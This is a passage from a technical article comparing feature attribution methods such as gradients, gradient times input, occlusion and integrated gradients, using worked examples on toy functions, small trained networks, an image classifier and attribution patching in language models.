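The scores for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, are harder to interpret. For (1, 2, 6) the mean is 3, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 9, and the variance is 14/3, or about 4.67. The partial derivative for each number is 2/n times the number minus the mean, which gives −1.33, −0.67 and 2. Multiplying each derivative by its number gives −1.33, −1.33 and 12.

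Moving either the 1 or the 2 to the mean would lower the variance, and the 1 is twice as far from the mean as the 2. But from these products, a reader would probably conclude that both numbers make the list less spread out, and by the same amount. The negative signs are relative to zero, not the mean. Lowering the 1 to 0 would increase the variance, so having a 1 there reduces the variance compared with having a 0.

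Suppose that each of the three features also averages 3 over the data. Occlusion then gives scores of 1.78, 0.44 and 4, which are in the same proportions as the squared distances, 4 to 1 to 9. These are about as informative as scores for a variance can be. They add up to 6.22 instead of the variance, 4.67, because replacing one number also changes the mean, and with it the distances of the other numbers from the mean. The good result depends on the reference value, since replacing each feature with zero instead gives −1.56, −2.22 and 4.

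Adding 10 to every number changes neither the variance nor its gradient, but it changes gradient times input from (−1.33, −1.33, 12) to (−14.67, −8, 32). Checking the total wouldn't reveal a problem, because both sets of scores sum to 9.33, twice the variance, which follows from Euler's rule. Mean-replacement occlusion gives the same scores as before, since the means also rise by 10. Zero-reference occlusion is no better than gradient times input here, giving about −41.6, −40 and −24.9 after the shift. Both methods have this problem because they compare the input with a fixed zero. Experiments on image classifiers have used the same kind of shift to expose it.

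### Flat regions, thresholds and redundant features

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues use as a counterexample, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 it is flat, or saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Someone who took those zeros as contributions would conclude that x did not affect the output, even though x is the only feature. If the biases are counted as inputs, gradient times input attributes the whole output to them.

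Occlusion with a mean of 0 gives the right contribution, 1. With a mean of 1.5 it gives 0, because the function is already flat there. That 0 is also correct, but it means only that this input produces the same output as a typical one.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the full account of DeepLIFT, examines ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the output and all the scores are zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input jumps to 10.1 for x, with −10 for the bias. Heatmaps don't usually show biases, so a reader would see a contribution about a hundred times larger than the output. Replacing x with zero gives an occlusion score of 0.1, and this score grows without a jump as x passes the threshold.

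All three methods fail on some functions. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that computes min(1, a + b). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and either feature alone is enough to produce it. A small change to either feature has no effect, so the gradient is zero, and so is its product with the input. Removing either feature leaves the other, which keeps the output at 1. Both features therefore score zero on all three methods, and this agreement would make it easier to conclude, wrongly, that the model uses neither feature.

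Occluding features in pairs reveals the dependence, and on an image, occluding larger patches can too. But the number of pairs rises quickly, and an image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 of them. If any one of three patches is enough, pairs will also score zero, because occluding two leaves the third visible.

When a function needs both features at once, their occlusion scores add up to more than the change in output. The minimum of (1, 3) falls from 1 to 0 if either number becomes 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2. The sum can therefore be below or above the change in output, depending on whether the features are substitutes or complements. A reader who doesn't already know the function can't tell from single-feature scores how much to correct them.

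### Features that matter only in combination

XOR (exclusive or) takes two yes-or-no features, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. On the four possible inputs it equals a + b − 2ab. At (1, 0) the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b, which correctly indicates that lowering a or raising b would lower the output. Gradient times input gives 1 for a and 0 for b, because b is zero. Changing either feature would flip the output, but a reader could easily take these scores to mean that only a mattered.

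With means of 0.5, occlusion gives both features a score of 0.5. This correctly treats them as equals, but the scores sum to 1, while the output is only 0.5 higher than it would be at the means. As with the product, raising a from 0.5 to 1 with b at its mean doesn't change the output, and neither does lowering b with a at its mean. The whole difference of 0.5 comes from changing both features together, and occlusion counts it once for each feature.

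Occlusion also gives the same scores, −0.5 and −0.5, at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). The output is 0 at (0, 0) because neither feature is on, and 0 at (1, 1) because the two features cancel out. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, report the same problem for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives both inputs identical scores.

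Their remedy, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own scores, which produces a score for every pair of features. For a + b − 2ab at (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 on its own, and the pair gets −0.5 in each of its two orders. These four scores sum to the output, 0, and the negative ones show the cancellation. At (0, 0) all four are zero. The method produces n² scores instead of n, which is a lot to read for an image.

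Another difficulty with XOR is that many formulas match it on all four inputs. For example, (a − b)² gives the same outputs as a + b − 2ab, but its gradient at (1, 0) is (2, −2), and occlusion with means of one half gives each feature 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the features are only ever 0 or 1, no data can distinguish between these formulas. The scores therefore depend partly on how a model behaves between the inputs that occur.

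The methods can also disagree on a smooth function in which no feature saturates. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use this formula, in which all six inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f = ⅔ × e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ × sin(x₂) + x₂

The inputs x₄ and x₅ don't appear in the function. At the test point, (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), the output is about 1.40, and all three methods correctly give both inputs a score of zero.

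The three methods give different scores for x₀ and x₁, which affect the output only through their sum. The gradient is 1.37 for both. Gradient times input gives 0.33 and 0.66, because x₁ is twice as large as x₀ in this input. Occlusion with means of 0.5 gives −0.41 and −0.03, because x₁ is close to its mean. Depending on the method, someone comparing the two features would conclude that they matter equally, that x₁ matters twice as much, or that x₁ hardly matters.

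Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that a feature's importance should reflect the expected error in predicting the output without knowing that feature's value. They compared this error with each method's scores, ignoring signs. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the gradient, 0.82 for gradient times input and 0.59 for integrated gradients. Gradient times input did worse than the gradient because it ranked x₀ below x₃. These correlations are for one point on one function, and on a trained text classifier the gradient had the lowest correlation of the three.

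### Units and references for numerical outputs

A logit of 3.2 is hard for most people to interpret, so users of classifiers mostly look at which features score highest. When a model outputs a price or an energy, users are more likely to read the scores literally. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) presents this as an opportunity, because the scores can have the same unit as the prediction. For the house 12 kilometres out, the occlusion score of −60 for distance means that the predicted price is $60,000 lower than it would be at the average distance.

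Gradient times input scores can have the right unit and still sum to the wrong total. If the three numbers in the variance example are lengths in metres, the variance is 4.67 square metres. The scores are also in square metres, but they sum to 9.33, twice the variance. When the unit matters, Letzgus and colleagues strongly prefer methods whose scores sum to the prediction. They add that rescaling can always force the right sum, but that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed. Halving the variance scores gives −0.67, −0.67 and 6, which have the correct total but the same misleading signs.

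The unit also doesn't specify what the scores are relative to. A yes-or-no classifier has a natural reference output, the threshold where its answer changes, but numerical outputs have no equivalent. Letzgus and colleagues therefore argue that the user's question should include the reference, for example by asking why an item is worth $1,200 today instead of its usual $1,000.

They illustrate this with an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, so the item sells for 1,100. Relative to a price of zero, each bidder deserves roughly half the credit, since either bid alone would have pushed the price far above zero. But if the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't accept less, the gain to explain is only 100, and only the first bidder contributes to it.

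For the auction, gradient times input gives scores of 1,100 and 0, and zero-reference occlusion gives 200 and 0. Neither pair is the answer to the seller's question. The seller has to change the reference for the inputs. If occlusion replaces each bid with 1,000, the scores are 100 and 0, which is correct. Subtracting 1,000 from the output instead would leave the scores unchanged, because a constant affects neither the derivatives nor the difference between two outputs.

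However, other pairs of bids also produce a price of 1,000, so choosing a reference output doesn't determine the reference input. With reference bids of 0 and 1,000, occlusion again gives 200 and 0. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking a reference input arbitrarily can bias the explanation. They instead adapt layer-wise relevance propagation, either by retraining the network on a band of outputs around the reference or by rewriting its last layers. On five small datasets, both approaches did substantially better than shifting or scaling the original scores when judged against Shapley values, a much slower method from game theory.

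The output for an average input can be far from the average output, so it can be misleading to describe mean-replacement scores as relative to an average prediction. In the variance example, setting all three numbers to their means gives (3, 3, 3), whose variance is 0, the lowest possible value and far from a typical one.

Changing the units of measurement can move the reference too. For a function that averages three thermometer readings of 10, 20 and 30 °C, gradient times input gives scores of 3.3, 6.7 and 10, so the third reading seems to contribute three times as much as the first. In kelvins, the readings are about 283, 293 and 303, and the scores are almost equal at 94.4, 97.7 and 101.1. Switching the house-price model to square feet had no such effect, because square feet and square metres share a zero point. The gradient is one third for every thermometer on both scales. Mean-replacement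 occlusion is also unaffected, because the means shift along with the readings.

### Functions with no single right split

Some of these functions have a correct division of credit. If the output depends on only one feature, that feature's contribution is the whole change from the reference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and sensitivity (b) together imply this. If the output is a sum of one-feature functions, linearity extends the result to each term. Mean-replacement occlusion gives the correct contributions for all such functions. The zero that gradient times input returns for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is therefore wrong as a contribution relative to a reference of zero.

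When features interact, the axioms may not single out one set of scores. For the minimum of (1, 3) with zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, in every order, and averages the change each one makes. The minimum stays at 0 until the second number is added, when it rises to 1. Each number comes second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Both sets of scores sum to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

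Shrikumar and colleagues argue more firmly that giving all the credit to one number is misleading, because the smaller number would contribute nothing if the larger one were 0. They designed a rule for DeepLIFT that gives half the credit to each. I think the better choice depends on what the scores are for.

Someone who wants to raise the output should raise the smaller number, since raising the larger one does nothing. If the goal is instead to find which features are necessary for the output, the scores should identify both, and the occlusion scores of 1 and 1 do this most clearly, even though they sum to 2.

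Economists have long studied the same problem as cost sharing. Suppose three airlines need runways of length 5, 4.9 and 0, and a shared runway costs as much as the longest length required. A standard solution, which is also the Shapley value, splits the cost of the first 4.9 equally between the two airlines that need it and charges the last 0.1 to the airline that needs the extra length. The shares are 2.55, 2.45 and 0. Compared with these shares, gradient times input (5, 0, 0) overcharges the first airline, and occlusion (0.1, 0, 0) leaves 4.9 of the cost unpaid. But the airline that needs 4.9 could object that the runway would be built anyway, and nothing in the cost function refutes this.

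Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is a good reply to the complaint that a method divides the credit for a minimum or a product wrongly, but it doesn't cover every case in the table. For min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), any complete division relative to zero must share out a total of 1, and symmetry then requires half for each feature. All three methods return zeros, which correctly describe the effects of small changes and single removals but aren't shares of the output under any set of axioms that includes completeness. Likewise, the jump from 12 to 32 in the variance example is defensible only if zero is a meaningful value for the numbers involved, as it is for lengths in metres but not for temperatures in Celsius.

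## Networks trained to estimate simple functions

Unlike the functions in the last section, which had exact formulas, a trained network only approximates the function behind its data. Training usually measures only the output error on training examples, but the gradient methods use the network's slope, and occlusion uses its output on an altered input. A network with a tiny training error can still be badly wrong on both.

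### Small output errors, large gradient errors

Suppose the true function is f(x) and a network has learned

g(x) = f(x) + e × sin(x / e²)

A sine never goes above 1 or below −1, so the network is within e of the truth everywhere. Its slope is

g′(x) = f′(x) + (1/e) × cos(x / e²)

which can be off by as much as 1/e. With e = 0.01, the output is wrong by at most 0.01 and the gradient by up to 100. A smaller e makes the output better and the gradient worse.

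Suppose a network estimates f(x) = 2x to within e = 0.01. At x = 1 it outputs 1.997 instead of 2, but its gradient is −93.2 instead of 2. Gradient times input is also −93.2. Mean-replacement occlusion, with a mean of 0, gives 1.997, close to the correct 2. Occlusion subtracts the output on the altered input from the output on the original, so if both are within e of the true values, the score is within 2e of the true difference. This guarantee holds only if the network is also accurate on the altered input.

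The gradient of −93.2 correctly describes the network. Raising x by 0.0001 lowers the output by about 0.006. But raising x by 0.1 increases the output by about 0.2, as it would for the true function, and most people who ask about sensitivity have a change of that size in mind. Averaging the slope over an interval of width w reduces the error in the slope to at most 2e/w, which is 0.2 for a width of 0.1.

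Real networks rarely wiggle this much. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) measured how much gradients suffer in practice, by fitting three kinds of network to 120 equations from physics. The paper predicts the gradient error from two other quantities:

gradient error ≈ √(output error × curvature of the error)

Each quantity is a root-mean-square average over many inputs, and curvature means the size of the second derivatives. In 356 of the 360 fits, the measured gradient error was within a factor of two of this prediction. The formula also works for the sine example, where the output error is proportional to e and its curvature to 1/e³, so the square root of their product is proportional to 1/e.

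So a network that fits the values well can still have bad gradients if it curves too much between the data points. Among networks trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, the typical curvature was about right, but on 25 of the 120 equations the networks had over 10% too much curvature, and the worst case was off by a factor of about three. The formula also implies that if the curvature stays the same, cutting the output error by a factor of 100 cuts the gradient error by only a factor of 10. The formula doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, which have no second derivative at their creases.

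Overfitting is one source of excess curvature. *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values* (2022) compares it to Runge's phenomenon, in which a polynomial passes exactly through evenly spaced points but swings widely between them. Engineers who use a network's gradients to improve a design have the same problem. *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a network can accurately predict how a system responds and still give inaccurate design gradients, because its derivatives may be inaccurate.

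### How much data a gradient needs

Statisticians have worked out how much harder it is to estimate a slope than a value. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered an unknown function of d inputs that can be differentiated p times. He proved that with n samples, the best achievable error in estimating a derivative of order m shrinks in proportion to

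n^(−r), where r = (p − m) / (2p + d)

The function is the case m = 0, and its gradient is m = 1. For a function of one input with two derivatives, r is 2/5 for the function and 1/5 for the gradient, so 100,000 samples give errors of order 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. Reducing the gradient error to 0.01 would take about 10 billion samples.

| Inputs (d) | Derivatives (p) | Error in the function | Error in the gradient |
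|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

These are orders of magnitude for 100,000 samples, and they leave out constants that depend on the problem. The errors are smaller for smoother functions, and both become much larger with more inputs.

A classic method achieves these rates by fitting a polynomial to the noisy samples near a point and then differentiating it. Aizenbud and Sober (2021) describe this method in *Convergence rates of vector-valued local polynomial regression* and prove that it reaches the same rates when the function outputs a very long list of numbers instead of a single number.

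Stone's result concerns the hardest functions of a given smoothness, so it doesn't imply that every network has poor gradients. For example, a network trained on noise-free sums of two numbers can learn a nearly perfect slope. But a good test score on noisy data is weaker evidence that the gradient is accurate than that the output is.

### What the data leave open

Sometimes no amount of data is enough. Suppose two features, a and b, are equal in every training example, and the target equals a. The networks (a + b)/2 and 10a − 9b both have zero error on all such data. At a = b = 3, with means of 1, their scores are very different:

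| Network | Gradient | Gradient times input | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| 10a − 9b | 10, −9 | 30, −27 | 20, −18 |

Both networks fit the training data equally well. Plain gradient descent changes both weights of a linear model by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

Occlusion's guarantee no longer holds here, because setting a to 1 while b stays at 3 produces an input on which the error could be any size. The same problem arises in the next experiment, where the networks estimate their target to within about 0.01.

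### Networks that add or subtract two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to do arithmetic and checked whether attribution methods could recover the numbers involved. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Units called gates control what goes into the memory, what stays and what comes out.

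Each step of the sequence is a pair of numbers, one of which is always zero. At two random steps, the non-zero number is in the first slot, and these are the two relevant numbers. At all other steps, it is in the second slot, and the network should ignore it. One task is to add the two relevant numbers, and the other is to subtract the later one from the earlier one.

Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single memory unit. They used 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps for training and 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps for the final test. The numbers for addition were positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while those for subtraction were all positive. Every network reached a mean squared error below 0.0001, which means a typical error of less than 0.01.

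They then gave each step a score. Gradient times input used the sum over the two slots, and occlusion replaced the whole pair with zeros. In a sum or a difference, each relevant number's contribution relative to zero is the number itself, with a minus sign for the one subtracted, and every other step should score zero. Averaged over the 50 networks, the results were:

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two relevant steps |
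|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, gradient times input | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 99.7% |
| Addition, occlusion | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |

Both methods did almost perfectly on addition. On subtraction, occlusion put only 25.4% of its total score, ignoring signs, on the two steps that mattered. Spreading the score evenly over 13 or 14 steps would have put about 15% there. The two relevant scores should also add up to the output, but the mean squared difference between their sum and the output was 0.05, compared with about 0.04 for guessing zero every time.

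The 50 subtraction networks were all accurate, but their occlusion scores varied widely. The share of the total score that fell on the relevant steps had a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points across networks, compared with 0.6 for gradient times input. So two networks with equally good test results could produce different occlusion maps for the same sequence.

Arras and colleagues think occlusion probably failed because of an "out-of-sample" effect. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so occluding one produces a sequence unlike any in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the score went to steps without a relevant number, and occluding one of those steps leaves both relevant numbers in place.

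However, a pair of zeros never occurred in training either. A zero in the second slot always meant that the first slot held a relevant number. A subtraction network has to track which relevant number came first, and it could use that zero to do so. Replacing an irrelevant step with zeros might then make the network behave as if another relevant number had arrived. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the explanation would fit the success on addition, where order doesn't matter and a network only has to sum the first slots.

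These results are for zero replacement. In the addition task, the numbers were equally likely to be positive or negative, so every mean was zero and mean replacement would have given the same scores. In the subtraction task, the means were not zero. For sequences of 14 steps, the average pair is about (0.11, 0.64), which is closer to an ordinary irrelevant step, such as (0, 0.75), than a pair of zeros is. Mean replacement might therefore have done better, so the 25.4% should not be taken as a result for it, although the average pair, like the pair of zeros, never appeared in training.

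Plain gradients are missing from the table because they did poorly. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), a companion chapter, reports that they performed "very poorly" but gives no figures. For addition, a network that sums the first slots has a slope of 1 for the first slot of every step, because a number placed in any of them would count. The gradient therefore gives every step the same score, whatever the numbers are. Gradient times input removes the irrelevant steps by multiplying their slopes by zero. This works because zero in the first slot means "no number here", so the method's reference value of zero happens to be the right one.

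The chapter adds that passing this test doesn't show that a method can explain a complicated network, but suggests that a method that fails on networks this small, with only 17 trainable parameters, is generally less suitable. I think failure is weak evidence against occlusion, because it may depend on using zeros as the replacement. The results also may not extend to slightly larger networks. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed both tests with a single memory unit but did worse with more, possibly because the gates had begun to store the numbers too.

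The ranking also reversed on a more realistic task. Arras and colleagues used an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the word each method scored highest. They scaled the resulting loss of accuracy so that removing random words scored 0 and removing the words ranked highest by probability-based occlusion scored 100. Gradient times input scored 66 and the squared gradient 35. As they acknowledge, this test favours occlusion because it measures almost the same thing as occlusion does.

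### Networks trained on logic gates

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used logical functions instead of arithmetic ones. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates, some with one gate and others with several gates feeding into a final one. Most datasets also included features that had no effect on the answer. In most datasets each feature was either −1 (false) or 1 (true). In some it had four values, so that its truth value alternated as the feature increased. Of these, −0.333 and 1 counted as true and the other two as false.

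The datasets contained every possible combination of feature values, so one can list the features needed for each answer. For an AND gate, all the inputs are needed to show that the output is true, but one false input is enough to show that it is false. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers. About 75% of these models reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those.

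The 14 attribution methods tested did not include plain gradients, gradient times input or mean replacement. The most similar were integrated gradients and feature permutation, which replaces a feature's value with one from another example. DeepLIFT is also related, since it matches gradient times input in some ReLU networks.

The main measure is strict. A method fails on an input if any needed feature scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. When several sets of features would each be enough, one fully recovered set should count as a success. For five of the methods, the results were:

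| Method | Inputs where a needed feature scored too low | Relevant features that scored too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| Feature permutation | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| GradCAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 52.6% | 46.0% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate of all 14 methods on the first measure, and GradCAM++ had the highest. No method was fully reliable on any type of dataset, and datasets with XOR gates were difficult for all of them. Many methods also did worse when the answer required several features together than when any one of several features was enough.

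The results depended on how negative scores were treated. If features take the values −1 and 1, XOR can be written as (1 − ab)/2. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and gradient times input gives both features −0.5, as does mean replacement with means of zero. An irrelevant feature scores 0, so it ranks above both. Taking absolute values ranks the two needed features first. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried keeping the signs, setting negative scores to zero and taking absolute values, then chose whichever worked best for each method. They used absolute values for integrated gradients and set negative scores to zero for feature permutation.

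Both methods give a score of zero to any feature that a network ignores, and after these adjustments no score can be negative. In each of these failures, a needed feature scored below an irrelevant one, so the network's output must depend on the irrelevant feature.

Feature permutation shows that this happens even on ordinary inputs, since the dataset contains every combination of values. The network's answers are all correct, but its raw outputs shift slightly when an irrelevant feature changes. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the same cause. A classifier reaches 100% accuracy when every output is on the right side of a threshold, which is an even weaker requirement than a small output error.

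The methods are still partly at fault. Shuffling a feature with two equally common values leaves its value unchanged about half the time. A needed feature then gets a score of exactly zero, and an irrelevant feature with even a tiny positive score outranks it. Mean replacement would avoid this problem, but it would set the feature to 0, which is neither true nor false and never appears in the data.

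In a second test, Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every feature that scored no higher than the best irrelevant one, then trained a new network on what was left. The new networks were often more accurate than logic based on the remaining values would allow, by 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and 54 for GradCAM++. Allowing for sensible guesses, such as assuming that an AND gate with unknown inputs is false, reduced these gaps to 14 and 20 points. The remaining gaps probably came from the pattern of masking. For example, if a method masks both inputs of an AND gate only when the answer is false, a network can learn to infer the answer from the masking alone.

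They conclude that a single number per feature is a bad explanation without more context, and recommend scoring pairs of features. Pairwise scores would help with the XOR datasets, but they wouldn't stop a network from responding to irrelevant features.

### A network with ten parameters

The experiments so far took the correct scores from the task, not from the network's weights. A very small network allows a more direct check. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family reads a list of numbers and picks the position of the second-largest. The smallest network ARC analyses in this family reads two numbers, so it must pick the position of the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes about one error in 13,000.

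Call the first number x and the second y. The network has two ReLU hidden units, no biases and one logit for each position. Let D be the second logit minus the first, so that a positive D means the network picks y. ARC shows that the trained network is made of six linear pieces. On each piece

D = p × x − q × y

where p and q are positive numbers that differ from piece to piece. On the two pieces next to the line x = y, p and q are equal to within about one part in 2,048. That near-equality is why the network is so accurate, since D then changes sign almost exactly where the two numbers are equal.

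ARC gives the trained weights only as ranges, but gives exact weights for a hand-built version that is always right. After input x, its hidden units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After input y, they are ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The first logit is the first unit minus the second, or y − x, and the second logit is x − y. So D = 2(x − y) for all x and y.

The table below is a worked example, not a finding from ARC's post. It applies the three methods to D, with means of zero because ARC draws the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The "altered" network is the hand-built one with the weights between hidden units changed from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 1.5. These weights are within ARC's ranges for the trained network, and the altered network still picks the right position for every pair of unequal numbers.

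| Network | Input (x, y) | D | Gradient | Gradient times input | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | (2, 1.5) | 1 | 2, −2 | 4, −3 | 4, −3 |
| Hand-built | (−1.5, −2) | 1 | 2, −2 | −3, 4 | −3, 4 |
| Altered | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 4, −4 | 8, −6 | 5, −4 |
| Altered | (2, 0.5) | 5 | 3, −2 | 6, −1 | 6, −1 |

For the hand-built network, the gradient matches the mechanism well, since the slopes are equal and opposite, as they should be for a network that compares two numbers. Gradient times input and occlusion give identical scores because the function is linear and the means are zero, but their scores are harder to connect to a comparison. In both of the first two rows, x is larger than y by 0.5 and D is 1, yet both scores change sign from one row to the next. The scores are correct as contributions relative to zero, since changing the first number from 0 to −1.5 does lower D.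 But a reader who saw only these scores might think the network treats positive and negative numbers differently.

The altered network gives the same answers as the hand-built one but different scores. At (2, 0.5) its gradient is 3 and −2, which makes the first number look more important, although the network's choice still depends only on which number is smaller. At (2, 1.5), gradient times input and mean replacement disagree because setting either number to zero moves the input onto a different linear piece. Like the altered network, the trained network has unequal slopes away from the line x = y.

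None of these scores would reveal why the trained network is so accurate, because its error rate depends on a difference of about one part in 2,048 between the slopes p and q, and slopes that close would look identical on a heatmap. Printing the gradients in full would show the difference, and one gradient from each of the six pieces would give the network's whole formula except the boundaries between pieces.

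This approach doesn't extend far, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. ARC says it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, but not a 432-parameter one that handles ten and is right 95.3% of the time. In the larger network, ARC found hidden units that approximately track the maximum of the numbers read so far, or the maximum with one number left out. If a unit computed the maximum exactly, its gradient wouldn't show which other numbers it compared, as in the earlier example of (5, 4.9, 0).

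## When the gradient does not reflect the prediction

We can partly check the heatmap of a 22-layer image classifier, even without a simple formula like the one ARC used for its ten-parameter network. If gradient times input shows how much each pixel contributed, the scores should add up to roughly the prediction, as long as the prediction for a black image is near zero. For one photograph and one of Google's classifiers, the sum was more than 20,000 times too small.

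### Flat regions

Inception, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, correctly labeled a photograph of a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961. According to *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, the gradient of this probability times the image summed to 0.000046. The resulting map highlighted pixels below a bridge that seem to have nothing to do with the boat.

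To find out why, the paper dims the photograph by multiplying every pixel by a number α between 0 (black) and 1 (the original). The probability jumps while the image is still very dark, then barely changes once α passes 0.2. The original photograph is therefore in a saturated region, where the gradient is tiny regardless of what the network used to make its prediction.

Part of the flatness comes from the softmax, since a probability can't rise above 1. At p = 0.999961, the softmax multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which is only 0.000039. Dividing the gradient by this factor gives the slope of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the scores then sum to about 1.2. The log-odds are about 10.2 for the photograph and below zero for a black image, so the local slope still accounts for less than an eighth of the rise. The division doesn't improve the heatmap, because it scales every score equally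 and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that the probability flattened for all 30 photographs they chose at random, in most cases by α = 0.2. The logits and the activations in the middle layers flattened too. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with high gradients were above the camera or to its left. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network didn't need those parts.

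They suspect that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, the problem is probably worst for the network's most confident predictions.

### Integrated gradients

Because the output rises while the image is dark, Sundararajan and colleagues' repair, integrated gradients, also uses the gradients of the darker images. For a reference input x′ and an actual input x, the score of feature i is

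IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x)

In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as a black image.
2. Create a series of inputs, often 50, evenly spaced between the reference and the actual input.
3. Backpropagate through each one and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each feature's average by its distance from the reference.

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps. At each point on the line, the gradient times the direction of travel is the rate at which the output changes, and adding up these rates gives the total change.

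Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 for min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), where the gradient and occlusion both gave zeros. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each feature is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Occlusion in effect averages a slope too, but it changes one feature while the other stays at 1, and the function is flat along that path.

In the fireboat example, the gradients of the darkest images highlighted the boat and its jet of water. At higher brightness, the area around the boat gained relative importance, but those gradients were so small that they added little to the total. Sundararajan and colleagues also compared the two methods on 150 photographs by removing the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of each image. The class score fell further when the pixels removed were those with the highest integrated gradients scores. They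 caution that images with so many missing pixels are often unnatural, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

The method still leaves the user to choose a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs and an embedding of zeros for text, and the Google blog post recommends a neutral input with a prediction near zero. The path is another choice. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model and paths through blurred versions of an image. Both choices affect the scores for a × b at (3, 4):

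| Reference | Path | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (0, 0) | Raise a, then b | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | Straight line | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | Raise a, then b | 2 | 9 | 11 |

All four rows satisfy completeness. The symmetry axiom rules out always raising *a* first, because that would divide the credit unequally even at (3, 3). None of the axioms determines the reference.

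With a black reference, the fireboat's scores also mostly reflect how the network behaves on images less than a fifth as bright as the original. The training data presumably contained few photographs that dark, so the repair replaces an uninformative gradient with gradients from unusual inputs.

### Saturation inside language models

Saturation also affects gradient scores for components inside a language model. These scores substitute for activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and records how the output changes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

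Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient times input applied to activations, as described earlier, with the contrasting prompt as the reference, so it also fails where the output is flat.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that attribution patching, which uses gradients, missed many important queries and keys. An attention head compares these vectors to decide how much weight to give each token. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights, and it is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is small.

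If only one key changes, the weight is a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), of the comparison score s. If s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.02.

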